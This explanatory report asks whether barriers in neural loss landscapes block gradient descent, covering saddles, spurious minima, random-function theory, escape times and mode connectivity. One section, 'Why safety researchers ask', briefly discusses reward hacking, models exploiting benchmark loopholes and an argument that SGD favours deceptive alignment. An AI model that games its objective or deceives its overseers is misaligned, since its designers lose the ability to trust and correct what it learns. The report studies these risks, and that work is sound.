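# Do high-dimensional neural loss landscapes contain barriers that block gradient descent?

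## What it would mean for a barrier to block gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It turns an input (a photograph, the opening of a sentence) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word), and the parameters determine which output comes out. Training is the search for good values of those parameters, and it needs a score for how badly the network is doing. That score is the loss. For $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the loss at a setting $\theta$ of all the parameters is

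$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ measures the error on one example, for instance the squared difference. Picture $L$ as height over a space with one dimension per parameter and you have the loss landscape. Large language models have billions of parameters, so the picture is a loose one.

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points uphill. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step is noisy. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps without noise, given by $d\theta/dt =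 -\nabla L(\theta)$. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate $-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, which is never positive, so gradient flow cannot pass through a region where the loss is higher than its current value, even to reach a lower loss beyond it.

People worried about this long before networks were large. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) quotes Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of neural networks, who complained that researchers made light of such traps and who expected trouble to grow with the number of input variables. In practice there has been less trouble than they expected, and wide networks train more easily than narrow ones. The worry may come partly from intuition about real hills. The essay *The Loss Landscape* points out that it is hard to put a wall between two points in a space of very many dimensions. This report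 is about whether that is true of the landscapes networks actually have.

Gradient flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a critical point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, helps distinguish these cases because its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, called strict because the loss curves downward in at least one direction. If some are zero, the Hessian may not determine the type. Strict saddles do not generally stop gradient descent permanently, since Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that, from a random start and with a small enough fixed step,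 the probability of converging to one is zero.

### Five things called barriers

The simplest obstacle is a spurious local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but higher than the lowest loss the network can reach. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is positive, gradient flow that comes close enough converges to that point.

A whole region can also trap gradient descent. In *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) consider all parameter settings with loss at most $c$. These settings may form several disconnected pieces, and a piece that contains no global minimum is called a spurious valley. Gradient flow cannot leave a spurious valley, because the loss would have to rise above $c$. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, then from every setting some continuous path reaches the lowest loss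 without the loss ever rising.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that in general neither a spurious valley nor a local minimum implies the other. A valley can slope down forever towards infinity and contain no minimum, and a local minimum can have a level path out. But a minimum with a positive definite Hessian does sit in a spurious valley, as *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) notes of some known examples in small networks.

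Gradient flow can get stuck even when a path that never rises leads to lower loss. Sun and colleagues plot a toy loss with two parameters, $(1 - v\,\phi(w))^2$ with $\phi(w) = -(w-1)^2/8$. At $v = w = 1$ the loss is 1, and no small move lowers it. Decreasing $v$ past zero keeps the loss at 1, and shifting $w$ then lowers it to 0. Gradient flow does not follow this path. If it starts at $v = 1$, $w = 1.1$, then $w$ returns to 1 while $v$ drifts by about 0.0025, and the flow stops. Arjevani and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in arbitrarily wide networks. Their networks compute $\sum_i \alpha_i (w_i \cdot x)^d$. When $d$ is even, the sign of each term depends only on its output weight $\alpha_i$. Gradient flow conserves $\alpha_i^2 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2/d$ for each neuron, so if that quantity starts out positive, $\alpha_i$ can never pass through zero. If, in addition, every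 $\alpha_i$ starts positive and the target function is negative everywhere, the flow either runs off to infinity or converges to a minimum that is not global. A proof that a path that never rises exists therefore rules out spurious valleys, but gradient flow can still stop permanently before reaching the lowest loss.

Much of the experimental literature measures something else, a ridge on the straight line between two solutions. For trained networks $A$ and $B$ of about equal loss, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard definition of the loss barrier as

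$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

The same subtraction works for a curved path. A ridge on the straight line does not by itself stop or slow gradient flow, because the flow need not follow that line. Some of these ridges arise mostly from how the neurons are labelled. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the network to a different point in parameter space without changing its function. Kiss and colleagues recount earlier work in which relabelling one network's neurons to match the other's removed the barrier, provided the networks were very wide. In their own image classifiers, at one and two times the standard width, large barriers remained even after relabelling.

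A plateau is a nearly flat region where a descending path exists but the gradient is tiny. It slows gradient flow without blocking it, though the delay can exceed any training budget. With a gradient of length 0.001, the loss falls by a millionth per unit of time. Saddles can also cause long delays. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed that plain gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to escape, while small random perturbations reduce the time to polynomial. A plateau is hard to distinguish from a trap by looking at the training curve. According to *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), a long flat stretch in the curve could mean a flat region, oscillation around a local minimum, or a slow detour round a large obstacle.

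The last case is an objective whose gradient carries no useful information about the solution. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) studies parities, where the right answer depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. At any given setting of the parameters, the gradient is with high probability essentially the same whichever bits matter, and a deeper or wider network does not help. This can happen without a hill in the loss landscape. In exact arithmetic, a trace of the signal might remain and gradient flow might only be very slow, but noise from finite samples hides that trace, so in practice training stops.

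In trial-and-error learning, missing data can look like a trap in the landscape, because a learner gets no feedback on actions it never tries. In a classroom exercise from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent on a grid can take a short path to a pit or a longer one to a goal. With a reward of 5 for the pit, the pit route is worth about 4.0 and the goal route 6.38. The agent still settled on the pit in all ten runs. Every training episode ended there, so it never got feedback from reaching the goal.

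### One landscape with a way round, one without

The one-parameter loss $f(x) = (x^2-1)^2$ has minima at $x = -1$ and $x = +1$, both with loss 0, and a barrier of height 1 between them at $x = 0$. Because there is only one parameter, every continuous path between the minima must cross the barrier.

Adding a second parameter $y$ can remove the barrier or leave it in place, depending on the loss. The loss $(x^2+y^2-1)^2$ still rises to 1 on the straight line from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, but it is zero on the whole circle of radius 1, so a path along the circle avoids the barrier. With the loss $(x^2-1)^2 + y^2$, every path between these points must cross the line $x=0$, where the loss is $1+y^2$, so the barrier stays at 1.

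When both minima are equally good, it doesn't matter which one gradient descent reaches. Subtracting $0.1x$ from each loss makes the right side lower than the left by about 0.2. With one parameter, the slope is then zero where $4x^3 - 4x - 0.1 = 0$. The good minimum is at $x \approx 1.012$ with loss $-0.101$, the top of the hump is at $x \approx -0.025$ with loss 1.001, and the trap is now at $x \approx -0.987$ with loss 0.099. To leave the trap, gradient descent would have to climb about 0.90.

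Both two-parameter losses keep a critical point at the trap, with $y = 0$. The mixed second derivative vanishes there in both, so the two remaining second derivatives are the eigenvalues of the Hessian:

- For $(x^2+y^2-1)^2 - 0.1x$, the curvature along $x$ is $12x^2 - 4 \approx 7.70$ and along $y$ it is $4(x^2-1) \approx -0.10$. The trap has become a strict saddle.
- For $(x^2-1)^2 + y^2 - 0.1x$, the curvature along $x$ is again 7.70, but along $y$ it is 2. The trap is still a minimum.

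In the circular landscape, even the smallest nudge off the axis sends gradient flow around to the good side, which now holds the only minimum. The escape is slow because the downward curvature is only 0.10. A sideways displacement of one millionth takes about 114 units of time to grow to a tenth, whereas motion along $x$ settles in a fraction of one unit. A gentler tilt would slow the escape further.

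The other landscape stays blocked because its two parameters never interact. Under gradient flow, $x$ obeys $dx/dt = -(4x^3 - 4x - 0.1)$, which does not contain $y$. Adding a million more terms like $y^2$ would not change how $x$ moves. Added dimensions help only when they interact with the old ones, and even then they may not remove the barrier. For example, $(x^2-1)^2 + x^2y^2$ mixes the two parameters but still has height 1 everywhere on the line $x=0$. Lee and colleagues illustrate their saddle theorem with $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2$, which is also a sum of separate terms. Gradient descent almost surely avoids its saddle, but for small steps the sign of the starting $y$ decides which of the two minima it reaches, and a barrier of height ¼ still separates them. So the number of parameters is not enough to determine whether a barrier blocks gradient descent without some knowledge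 of how they interact.

Real training is noisy, and noise can carry SGD over a barrier. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) estimated how long this takes in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*. In the simplest case, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the expected number of steps to climb a height $H$ grows like $\exp(2H/\eta\sigma^2)$. For the climb of 0.90 with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a step size of 0.1 gives roughly $e^{18}$, or 70 million steps. A step size of 0.01 gives $e^{180}$, far more steps than any training run could take. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the noise in a real network differs between directions. Still, the time SGD needs to cross a barrier depends strongly on its height, whereas gradient flow cannot cross a barrier of any height.

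### Why safety researchers ask

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the training objective in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that the resulting failure, reward hacking, is often a case of an agent optimising the objective exactly as written. In the example, suppose intended behaviour is at $x=-1$ and an exploit is at $x=+1$, with the tilt as the exploit's extra score. Lower reward corresponds to higher loss, so if the steps towards the exploit score worse than intended behaviour, they form a ridge that might stop training from reaching it. The usual candidate for such a step is clumsy manipulation that gets caught and penalised. An earlier essay, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, accepts that a model with a poor grasp of its own training might do worse by deceiving than by not deceiving, though it concludes that SGD favours deception overall.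 If the ridge is real and has no way round, designers could in principle rely on it or raise it, though it would protect only a network that starts on the intended side. If it resembles the hump inside the circle, it offers protection only until training moves sideways around it.

Training certainly produces some models that exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive, and the comparison does not show whether any ridge stood in the way.

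There are three broad views of what gradient descent encounters in a large network. The first is that with millions of dimensions, almost every potential trap has a downhill direction out of it, so barriers nearly disappear. The second is that real traps remain, and theorems support this view. For example, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a fixed target made of three units for which spurious minima persist however many neurons the network has. The third is that barriers are mostly irrelevant and gradient descent is stopped by flat regions, where a downhill direction exists but the slope is too small to follow in any reasonable time.

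## The view that high dimension turns traps into saddle points

A local minimum with no flat directions curves upward in every direction, which is one condition per parameter. Suppose that each of the $n$ eigenvalues of the Hessian at a critical point is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are positive is then $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for $n = 10$ and about $10^{-301{,}030}$ for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. With a million parameters, practically every critical point would be a saddle with about half a million downward directions, and gradient descent would almost always have a way down.

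Coin flips are a crude model because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. A better model is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian random numbers. Its eigenvalues behave like electric charges on a line that repel each other while a spring pulls each one towards zero. For large $n$ they spread into a semicircle-shaped distribution centred on zero, with half of them negative. Making them all positive means pushing the negative half past zero and crowding the charges together, and the energy this takes adds up over roughly $n^2/2$ pairs. Dean and Majumdar showed in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that the probability of all the eigenvalues being positive falls like $\exp(-0.2747\,n^2)$, where the constant is $(\ln 3)/4$. At $n = 10$ the formula gives about $10^{-12}$, though it is only a rough guide for a matrix this small. At $n = 10^6$ it gives about ten to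 the power of minus 119 billion.

This second figure is a spectacular one, but it does not describe the critical points of a function, even a random function.

### Critical points of a random function

A Gaussian random function is a bumpy surface whose heights follow a joint normal distribution, with nearby points at similar heights. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) calculates the average number of critical points such a function has at each height and index, where the index is the share of Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. Physicists wanted to understand glasses, and string theorists were trying to count the possible universes in their theory.

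At these critical points the eigenvalues again form a semicircle, but its centre can move. Sliding all the eigenvalues to the right together does not crowd them, so the probability that all are positive falls exponentially in $n$ and not in $n^2$. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that minima make up roughly $e^{-n}$ of all critical points. Treating the eigenvalues' signs as independent coin flips therefore gives a much closer estimate than the random matrix does. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the argument for neural networks, gives $e^{-n}$ as the order of the probability for an unconstrained random matrix. That is far too high for such a matrix but about right for the critical points.

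The semicircle's position matters more than the rarity of minima, because it depends on height. At a typical critical point of average height, half the directions lead down. At lower critical points, the semicircle sits further to the right, so fewer eigenvalues are negative. Below a certain threshold, nearly all critical points are minima. Bray and Dean's formulas give about 20% downward directions halfway from the average height to the threshold, and about 1.9% nine-tenths of the way there. In a million dimensions, 1.9% is still about 19,000 independent downward directions. High traps are therefore exponentially rare, and the minima lie near the bottom.

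Even if minima are a tiny share of a random function's critical points, there can still be exponentially many of them, because the function has exponentially many critical points over a large region. Bray and Dean calculate that this happens when the region is wider than a certain length. In a narrower region, there are almost surely no minima.

Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, worked out this dependence on size more fully. They count critical points with a fixed number $k$ of downward directions. In a small region, the expected number shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, for every $k$. In a large region, they prove that critical points form layers by height, with only minima at the lowest levels, then minima together with saddles that have one downward direction, and so on upward. In a range of sizes between these two cases,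 the layers disappear and one threshold height applies to every $k$. So even for random functions, high dimension places minima below saddles only if the region is also large compared with the bumps.

### Testing the idea on networks

People who trained networks had reasons to find this plausible. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) recalls that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s often failed to converge, and that their reputation for being finicky helped push researchers towards methods with convex losses. Larger networks trained more reliably, and repeated runs ended at different solutions with very similar performance.

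Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, checked whether Bray and Dean's relation between height and index held in real networks. They needed to find critical points of every kind, which gradient descent cannot do because it moves away from saddles. They instead used Newton's method, which jumps to where the gradient would be zero if the loss were exactly quadratic. Near a saddle this jump leads towards the saddle, so the method can find saddles even though this is a defect in an optimizer.

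Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points in small networks, using images of only 10 × 10 pixels. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they ran 200 searches. Half started from points along 20 training runs, with a little noise added, and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 100 three-layer networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and searched from there. In both cases, the points they found lay close to a rising curve, with a larger share of negative eigenvalues at higher error. However, the eigenvalue distribution had a large peak at zero rather than the shape of a semicircle. Dauphin and colleagues took the peak as a sign of a plateau around every critical point.

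Dauphin et al. (2014) drew a less optimistic conclusion from the counting argument than later readers often do. They thought saddles were the main difficulty in training, because the surrounding plateaus slow gradient descent so much that a saddle can look like a local minimum. They proposed the saddle-free Newton method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the absolute value of its eigenvalue. This lengthens steps in flat directions while keeping them pointed away from the saddle. On an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with seven hidden layers, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Continuing with the new method reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

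That result shows that SGD had stopped where descent was still possible. It is weaker evidence that a saddle was responsible, since longer steps would also help on a gentle slope with no critical point nearby. In a separate experiment on a small recurrent network, Dauphin and colleagues tried a damped Newton method after SGD had stalled, with little benefit. This fits their explanation, because such methods handle negative curvature badly, but one comparison is not enough to confirm it.

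### The spin-glass model

Dauphin and colleagues had found, but not explained, a resemblance between networks and random functions, which Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive. Their network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The network's output is a sum over all routes from an input to the output. Each route contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it if every unit on the route receives a positive input, and zero otherwise.

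To get from there to a random function, Choromanska and colleagues made several assumptions:

- Every route has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network one input feeds many routes.
- Whether a route is active is a coin flip that does not depend on the input.
- Most weights are redundant, and the distinct ones are spread almost evenly over the routes.
- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total.

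With these in place, and up to constants, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\, w_{i_1} w_{i_2}\cdots w_{i_H},$$

where $H$ is the number of layers, $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the network and the $X$ are independent Gaussian numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose spins are irregularly aligned. Mathematicians had already mapped its critical points. When $\Lambda$ is large, those with any fixed number of downward directions lie in a band between the lowest energy and $-\Lambda E_\infty$, where $E_\infty = 2\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. Within the band they form the same kind of layers as in a random function. Above it, a critical point is almost certainly a saddle with a great many downward directions.

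To check the model, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the 10 × 10 digits, each with one hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units. The final test losses varied less in larger networks, even after rescaling. For some of the smaller sizes, they also computed the Hessian at each solution and found either minima or saddles where about 1% of the eigenvalues were negative. These results agree with the model, but many other theories would also predict that large networks end up with similar losses. In addition, the model describes training loss, whereas the experiment compared test losses.

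The model also contains barriers, and they get higher as the network grows. Going from a minimum in one layer of the band to the global minimum requires a climb that grows at least in proportion to $\Lambda$, and Choromanska and colleagues expect the search for a lower minimum to take exponentially long. They do not consider this a problem, because all the minima in the band are nearly as good as the best one and the very lowest may overfit. Descent in the model ends in a real trap, although its loss is close to optimal. The model therefore contradicts the claim that barriers disappear in high dimension.

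It is unclear how closely the model resembles real networks. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) pointed out that the simplified loss doesn't depend on the correct answers, so it takes the same values whatever the network is supposed to learn. It doesn't include the nonlinearity either. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) redid the calculation without the restriction to ReLUs, but described the original assumptions about the network and its data as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses functions like the spin-glass energy as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent in high dimension, and no longer tries to derive explicit links between networks and spin glasses.

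### Linear networks, where the claim is a theorem

For deep linear networks, the claim does not depend on randomness. These networks multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, with no other operation in between, so they can compute only linear functions. Their loss is still not convex, because the weights multiply each other. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved, for one hidden layer and under some conditions, that every local minimum is a global minimum. They conjectured the same for deeper networks.

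Kawaguchi proved that for linear networks of any depth and layer widths, trained with squared loss, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. The proof assumes mild conditions on the data. There must be no more outputs than inputs, the matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $XY^{\top}$ built from the inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ must have full rank, and a related matrix must have distinct eigenvalues. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extends the result to other differentiable convex losses, given a condition on the network's structure. It also includes an example of a non-differentiable loss with a suboptimal local minimum.

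The smallest case has two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Its only critical point outside the global minima is the origin, where the loss is ½. The Hessian there has eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$, so the origin is a strict saddle, and increasing both weights together lowers the loss. But the global minima form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every path between the curves passes through a point where a weight is zero and the loss is ½, so a barrier separates them even though every local minimum is global. The barrier does no harm here because the loss is zero on both curves.

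With a third weight, the loss becomes $\tfrac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$, and every second derivative is zero at the origin. Setting all three weights to a small $t$ lowers the loss by only about $t^3$. Kawaguchi proved that saddles with no negative eigenvalue, like this one, exist in networks with two or more hidden layers, whereas all saddles are strict in networks with one. The escape theorems that follow assume strict saddles, so they do not cover these degenerate ones, which belong with the discussion of flat regions.

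### How long it takes to leave a saddle

Gradient descent near a strict saddle multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The factor is below one for positive $\lambda$ and above one for negative $\lambda$. A run ends at the saddle only if it starts with no displacement along the downward directions, which almost never happens with a random start. Lee and colleagues extended this result from the neighbourhood of a saddle to the whole space, but their theorem covers only the limit and does not bound the number of steps.

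Gradient descent usually escapes a single saddle quickly. Du and colleagues use the example $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with step size ¼, where each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. If $x_2$ starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 in 35 steps. Even if it starts at $10^{-100}$, it takes only 568 steps.

Gradient descent can become very slow when it has to pass many saddles in a row. Du and colleagues built a smooth function of $d$ variables on which gradient descent passes $d$ saddles before it reaches a minimum. As it leaves one saddle, it drifts closer to the exact line that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. If the first escape takes 10 steps and the factor is 2, twenty saddles take about 10 million steps. The starting points in their theorem are spread evenly over a cube, so the slowdown does not depend on an unusual starting point. It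 does not require high dimension either. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) reports exponentially slow escape on a function of two variables that is not pathological.

Adding a little noise to gradient descent solves this problem. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a method that runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient becomes small, then moves to a random point in a tiny surrounding ball and resumes descent. The starting points from which descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random move is very unlikely to land in it. With this method, escaping each saddle of the function built by Du and colleagues takes about the same time.

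Jin and colleagues' general bound grows with the dimension $d$ only as $\log^4 d$, whereas the bound in an earlier analysis grows at least as fast as $d^4$. Going from a million parameters to a billion multiplies $\log^4 d$ by about five. The improvement assumes that the gradient and the Hessian change no faster in the larger space, which might not hold when parameters are added.

The number of steps grows faster with the required accuracy than with the dimension. The guarantee is for a point where the gradient's norm is at most $\epsilon$ and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$, where $\rho$ limits how fast the Hessian can change. Reaching such a point takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. When only noisy gradients are available, as in SGD, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of order $1/\epsilon^4$,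 so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 10,000.

Both results are for methods that deliberately add noise equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues warn that the noise from random batches often varies too little in some directions for theorems of this type to apply. A method that gets past every strict saddle still ends at a local minimum, which may have a high loss. Showing that the final loss is low requires the separate claim that local minima have losses close to the global minimum.

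### Where the counting argument fails

High dimension does not produce saddles by itself, but it does when the curvatures vary in sign and are more or less unrelated. For example, the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2$ has exactly one critical point, which is a minimum for every $n$ because all $n$ curvatures are positive. Whether the curvatures of a given loss meet these conditions is an empirical question.

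Gradient descent can end in a bad minimum nearly every time, even when minima are exponentially rare among critical points. An example is the sum of $n$ copies of the tilted double well $(x^2-1)^2 - 0.1x$ from the previous section, one for each parameter. Each copy has a good minimum, a trap and a hump between them, so the sum has $3^n$ critical points, of which $2^n$ are minima. The fraction that are minima is $(2/3)^n$, which is 1.7% for $n = 10$ and about $10^{-176{,}091}$ for a million. Critical points with higher loss have more parameters at a hump, so the index rises with the loss. All the minima have an average loss per parameter between $-0.101$ and $0.099$, the bottom fifth of the range for critical points.

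Gradient flow rarely reaches the global minimum of this landscape, even though the statistics that made random functions look harmless make it look harmless too. Each parameter slides into whichever well it starts above and stays there. If ten parameters start at random between $-1$ and $1$, gradient flow reaches the global minimum about once in 800 tries. With a million parameters, it ends with almost half of them in the wrong well. Saddles vastly outnumber minima, but a whole region of starting points leads to each minimum and almost none lead to a saddle, so counting critical points equally doesn't show where gradient descent is likely to end. Bray and Dean raised a related worry about experiments on glasses, where physicists may bias the kinds of critical points they find by letting the system settle before searching.

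The example shows that the index can rise with loss, as Dauphin and colleagues reported, even when there are barriers all over the landscape. Real networks are not sums of separate terms, so the example does not establish that barriers are as widespread in their landscapes.

The Hessians of trained networks also differ from the random matrices in the argument. Dauphin and colleagues found a peak at zero where the theory had a semicircle, and Choromanska and colleagues describe minima where many eigenvalues are close to zero. Treating the sign of each eigenvalue as a coin flip leaves out the case of zero. When the curvature is close to zero in most directions, the signs of the remaining eigenvalues may not determine whether the loss can decrease. Kawaguchi adds that the Hessian at a given setting of the weights is fixed once the data and the architecture are fixed, so random matrix theory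 applies only if one assumes some randomness in them. Without that assumption the conclusion can be false, and mathematicians have proved that some ReLU networks have spurious minima.

The measurements themselves turned out to be shaky. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that searches like the one in 2014 can stop where there is no critical point. Newton's method and its relatives use the Hessian to predict how the gradient will change. If the loss is locally a straight slope along the direction of the gradient, the Hessian predicts no change, and the search has nothing to work with. Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat. Their example is

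$$f(x,y) = \tfrac14x^4 - 3x^2 + 9x + 0.9y^4 + 5y^2 + 40,$$

whose only critical point is at $x=-3$, $y=0$. At $x = \sqrt2$, $y = 0$ the slope along $x$ is about 3.3, but the second derivative along $x$ is zero. Many searches settle there. Gradient descent would simply carry on downhill.

To find out how often this happens, Frye and colleagues began with a linear autoencoder, whose critical points they could calculate on paper. Their search found true critical points whose index and loss matched the theory. When they stopped the runs early, accepting points where the gradient was still noticeable, the curve relating loss to index was badly wrong. They then ran 100 searches on a small nonlinear autoencoder with two hidden layers and digit images of 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14% reached what were probably critical points. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58% ended in neither.

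Frye and colleagues plotted index against loss for the flattest point on each run and got the familiar rising curve, even though most of these points were not critical points. The points that probably were critical did not follow the curve. They all had a low but nonzero index and the same loss as a network with every weight set to zero. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small a gradient they required before accepting a point, and Frye and colleagues think that the 2014 curve probably describes gradient-flat points.

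This does not prove that bad minima are common. Frye and colleagues say that initialization and training methods may well help networks avoid them. But they found a bad local minimum in a network with enough parameters to fit 50 randomly labelled images. All their networks were far smaller than practical ones, but they expect gradient-flat regions to be even more widespread in large networks, because Hessians tend to have more zero eigenvalues as the number of parameters grows.

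## The view that separately trained solutions are joined by low-loss paths

Searches for critical points can stop in the wrong places, as Frye and colleagues found, so researchers have also looked for barriers more directly. They take two trained networks and look for a path between their parameters along which the loss does not rise. A trained, low-loss setting of the parameters is called a mode, and two modes are mode connected if a continuous low-loss path joins them. If regions enclosed by high barriers were everywhere, networks trained from unrelated starting points should end up in different regions, with a barrier on every path between them. In 2018, two groups instead reported finding low-loss paths between such networks.

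### Searching for a path

The search keeps both trained networks, $w_a$ and $w_b$, fixed and draws a bent curve between them. A common choice is the quadratic Bézier curve

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_a + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The bend $\theta$ is a full set of network parameters, and it pulls the curve towards itself. The search adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss along the curve as small as possible:

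$$\ell(\theta) = \int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt.$$

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) describe the steps of the search in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*. The bend, $\theta$, starts at the midpoint between the two networks. Each step picks a random position $t$ on the path, computes the gradient of the loss for the network at that position, and moves the bend downhill. On a Bézier curve, the chain rule multiplies that gradient by $2t(1-t)$, so positions near the middle move the bend most. Gotmare and colleagues instead use two straight segments that meet at $\theta$. Because the bend then lies on the path, a successful search finds a third good network that is connected to each of the other two by a straight, low-loss line.

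The circular landscape $(x^2+y^2-1)^2$ from the first section illustrates the method. On the straight line from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the loss averages 0.53 and peaks at 1. The best bend is at about $(0, 2.12)$, which keeps the curve close to the circle and lowers the average loss to 0.019 and the peak to 0.049. (The loss is symmetric about the straight line, so a search that starts exactly on it must first be moved slightly to one side.) In the other landscape, $(x^2-1)^2+y^2$, no bend lowers the peak below 1.

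A path found this way puts an upper limit on the height of the lowest pass between two networks. A failed search is much less informative, because a better curve may exist.

### The 2018 results, and a problem with them

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained simple curves between image classifiers of three convolutional types (VGG, ResNet and Wide ResNet) and reported nearly constant training and test accuracy along them. On CIFAR-10, the highest training loss they reported along a path between two very deep ResNets was 0.022, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and about 0.01 for a well-trained one.

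In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) borrowed a technique that chemists use to find how a molecule changes from one stable shape to another. The method, AutoNEB, places a chain of points between two networks, moves the points downhill, and adds more where needed. It found essentially flat paths for plain convolutional networks, ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a 20-layer ResNet, the peak training loss along the path was 0.0324. They suggested thinking of minima as points on one connected low-loss surface instead of the bottoms of separate valleys.

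Gotmare and colleagues then tested whether the result held when the networks were trained differently. They trained a reference VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change to the training setup. One used batches of 4,000 images instead of 100, another used the Adam optimizer instead of SGD, and a third started from larger random weights. The other three changed the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay or the data augmentation. A one-bend path with accuracy close to that of its endpoints joined the reference network to every variant, although many researchers had expected large batches or a different optimizer to lead to isolated regions.

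*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) went beyond curves and built multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many separately trained networks. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) fitted surfaces through sets of weights under arbitrary constraints. There seems to be a great deal of low-loss space, and researchers can shape a path through it fairly freely by training the path directly.

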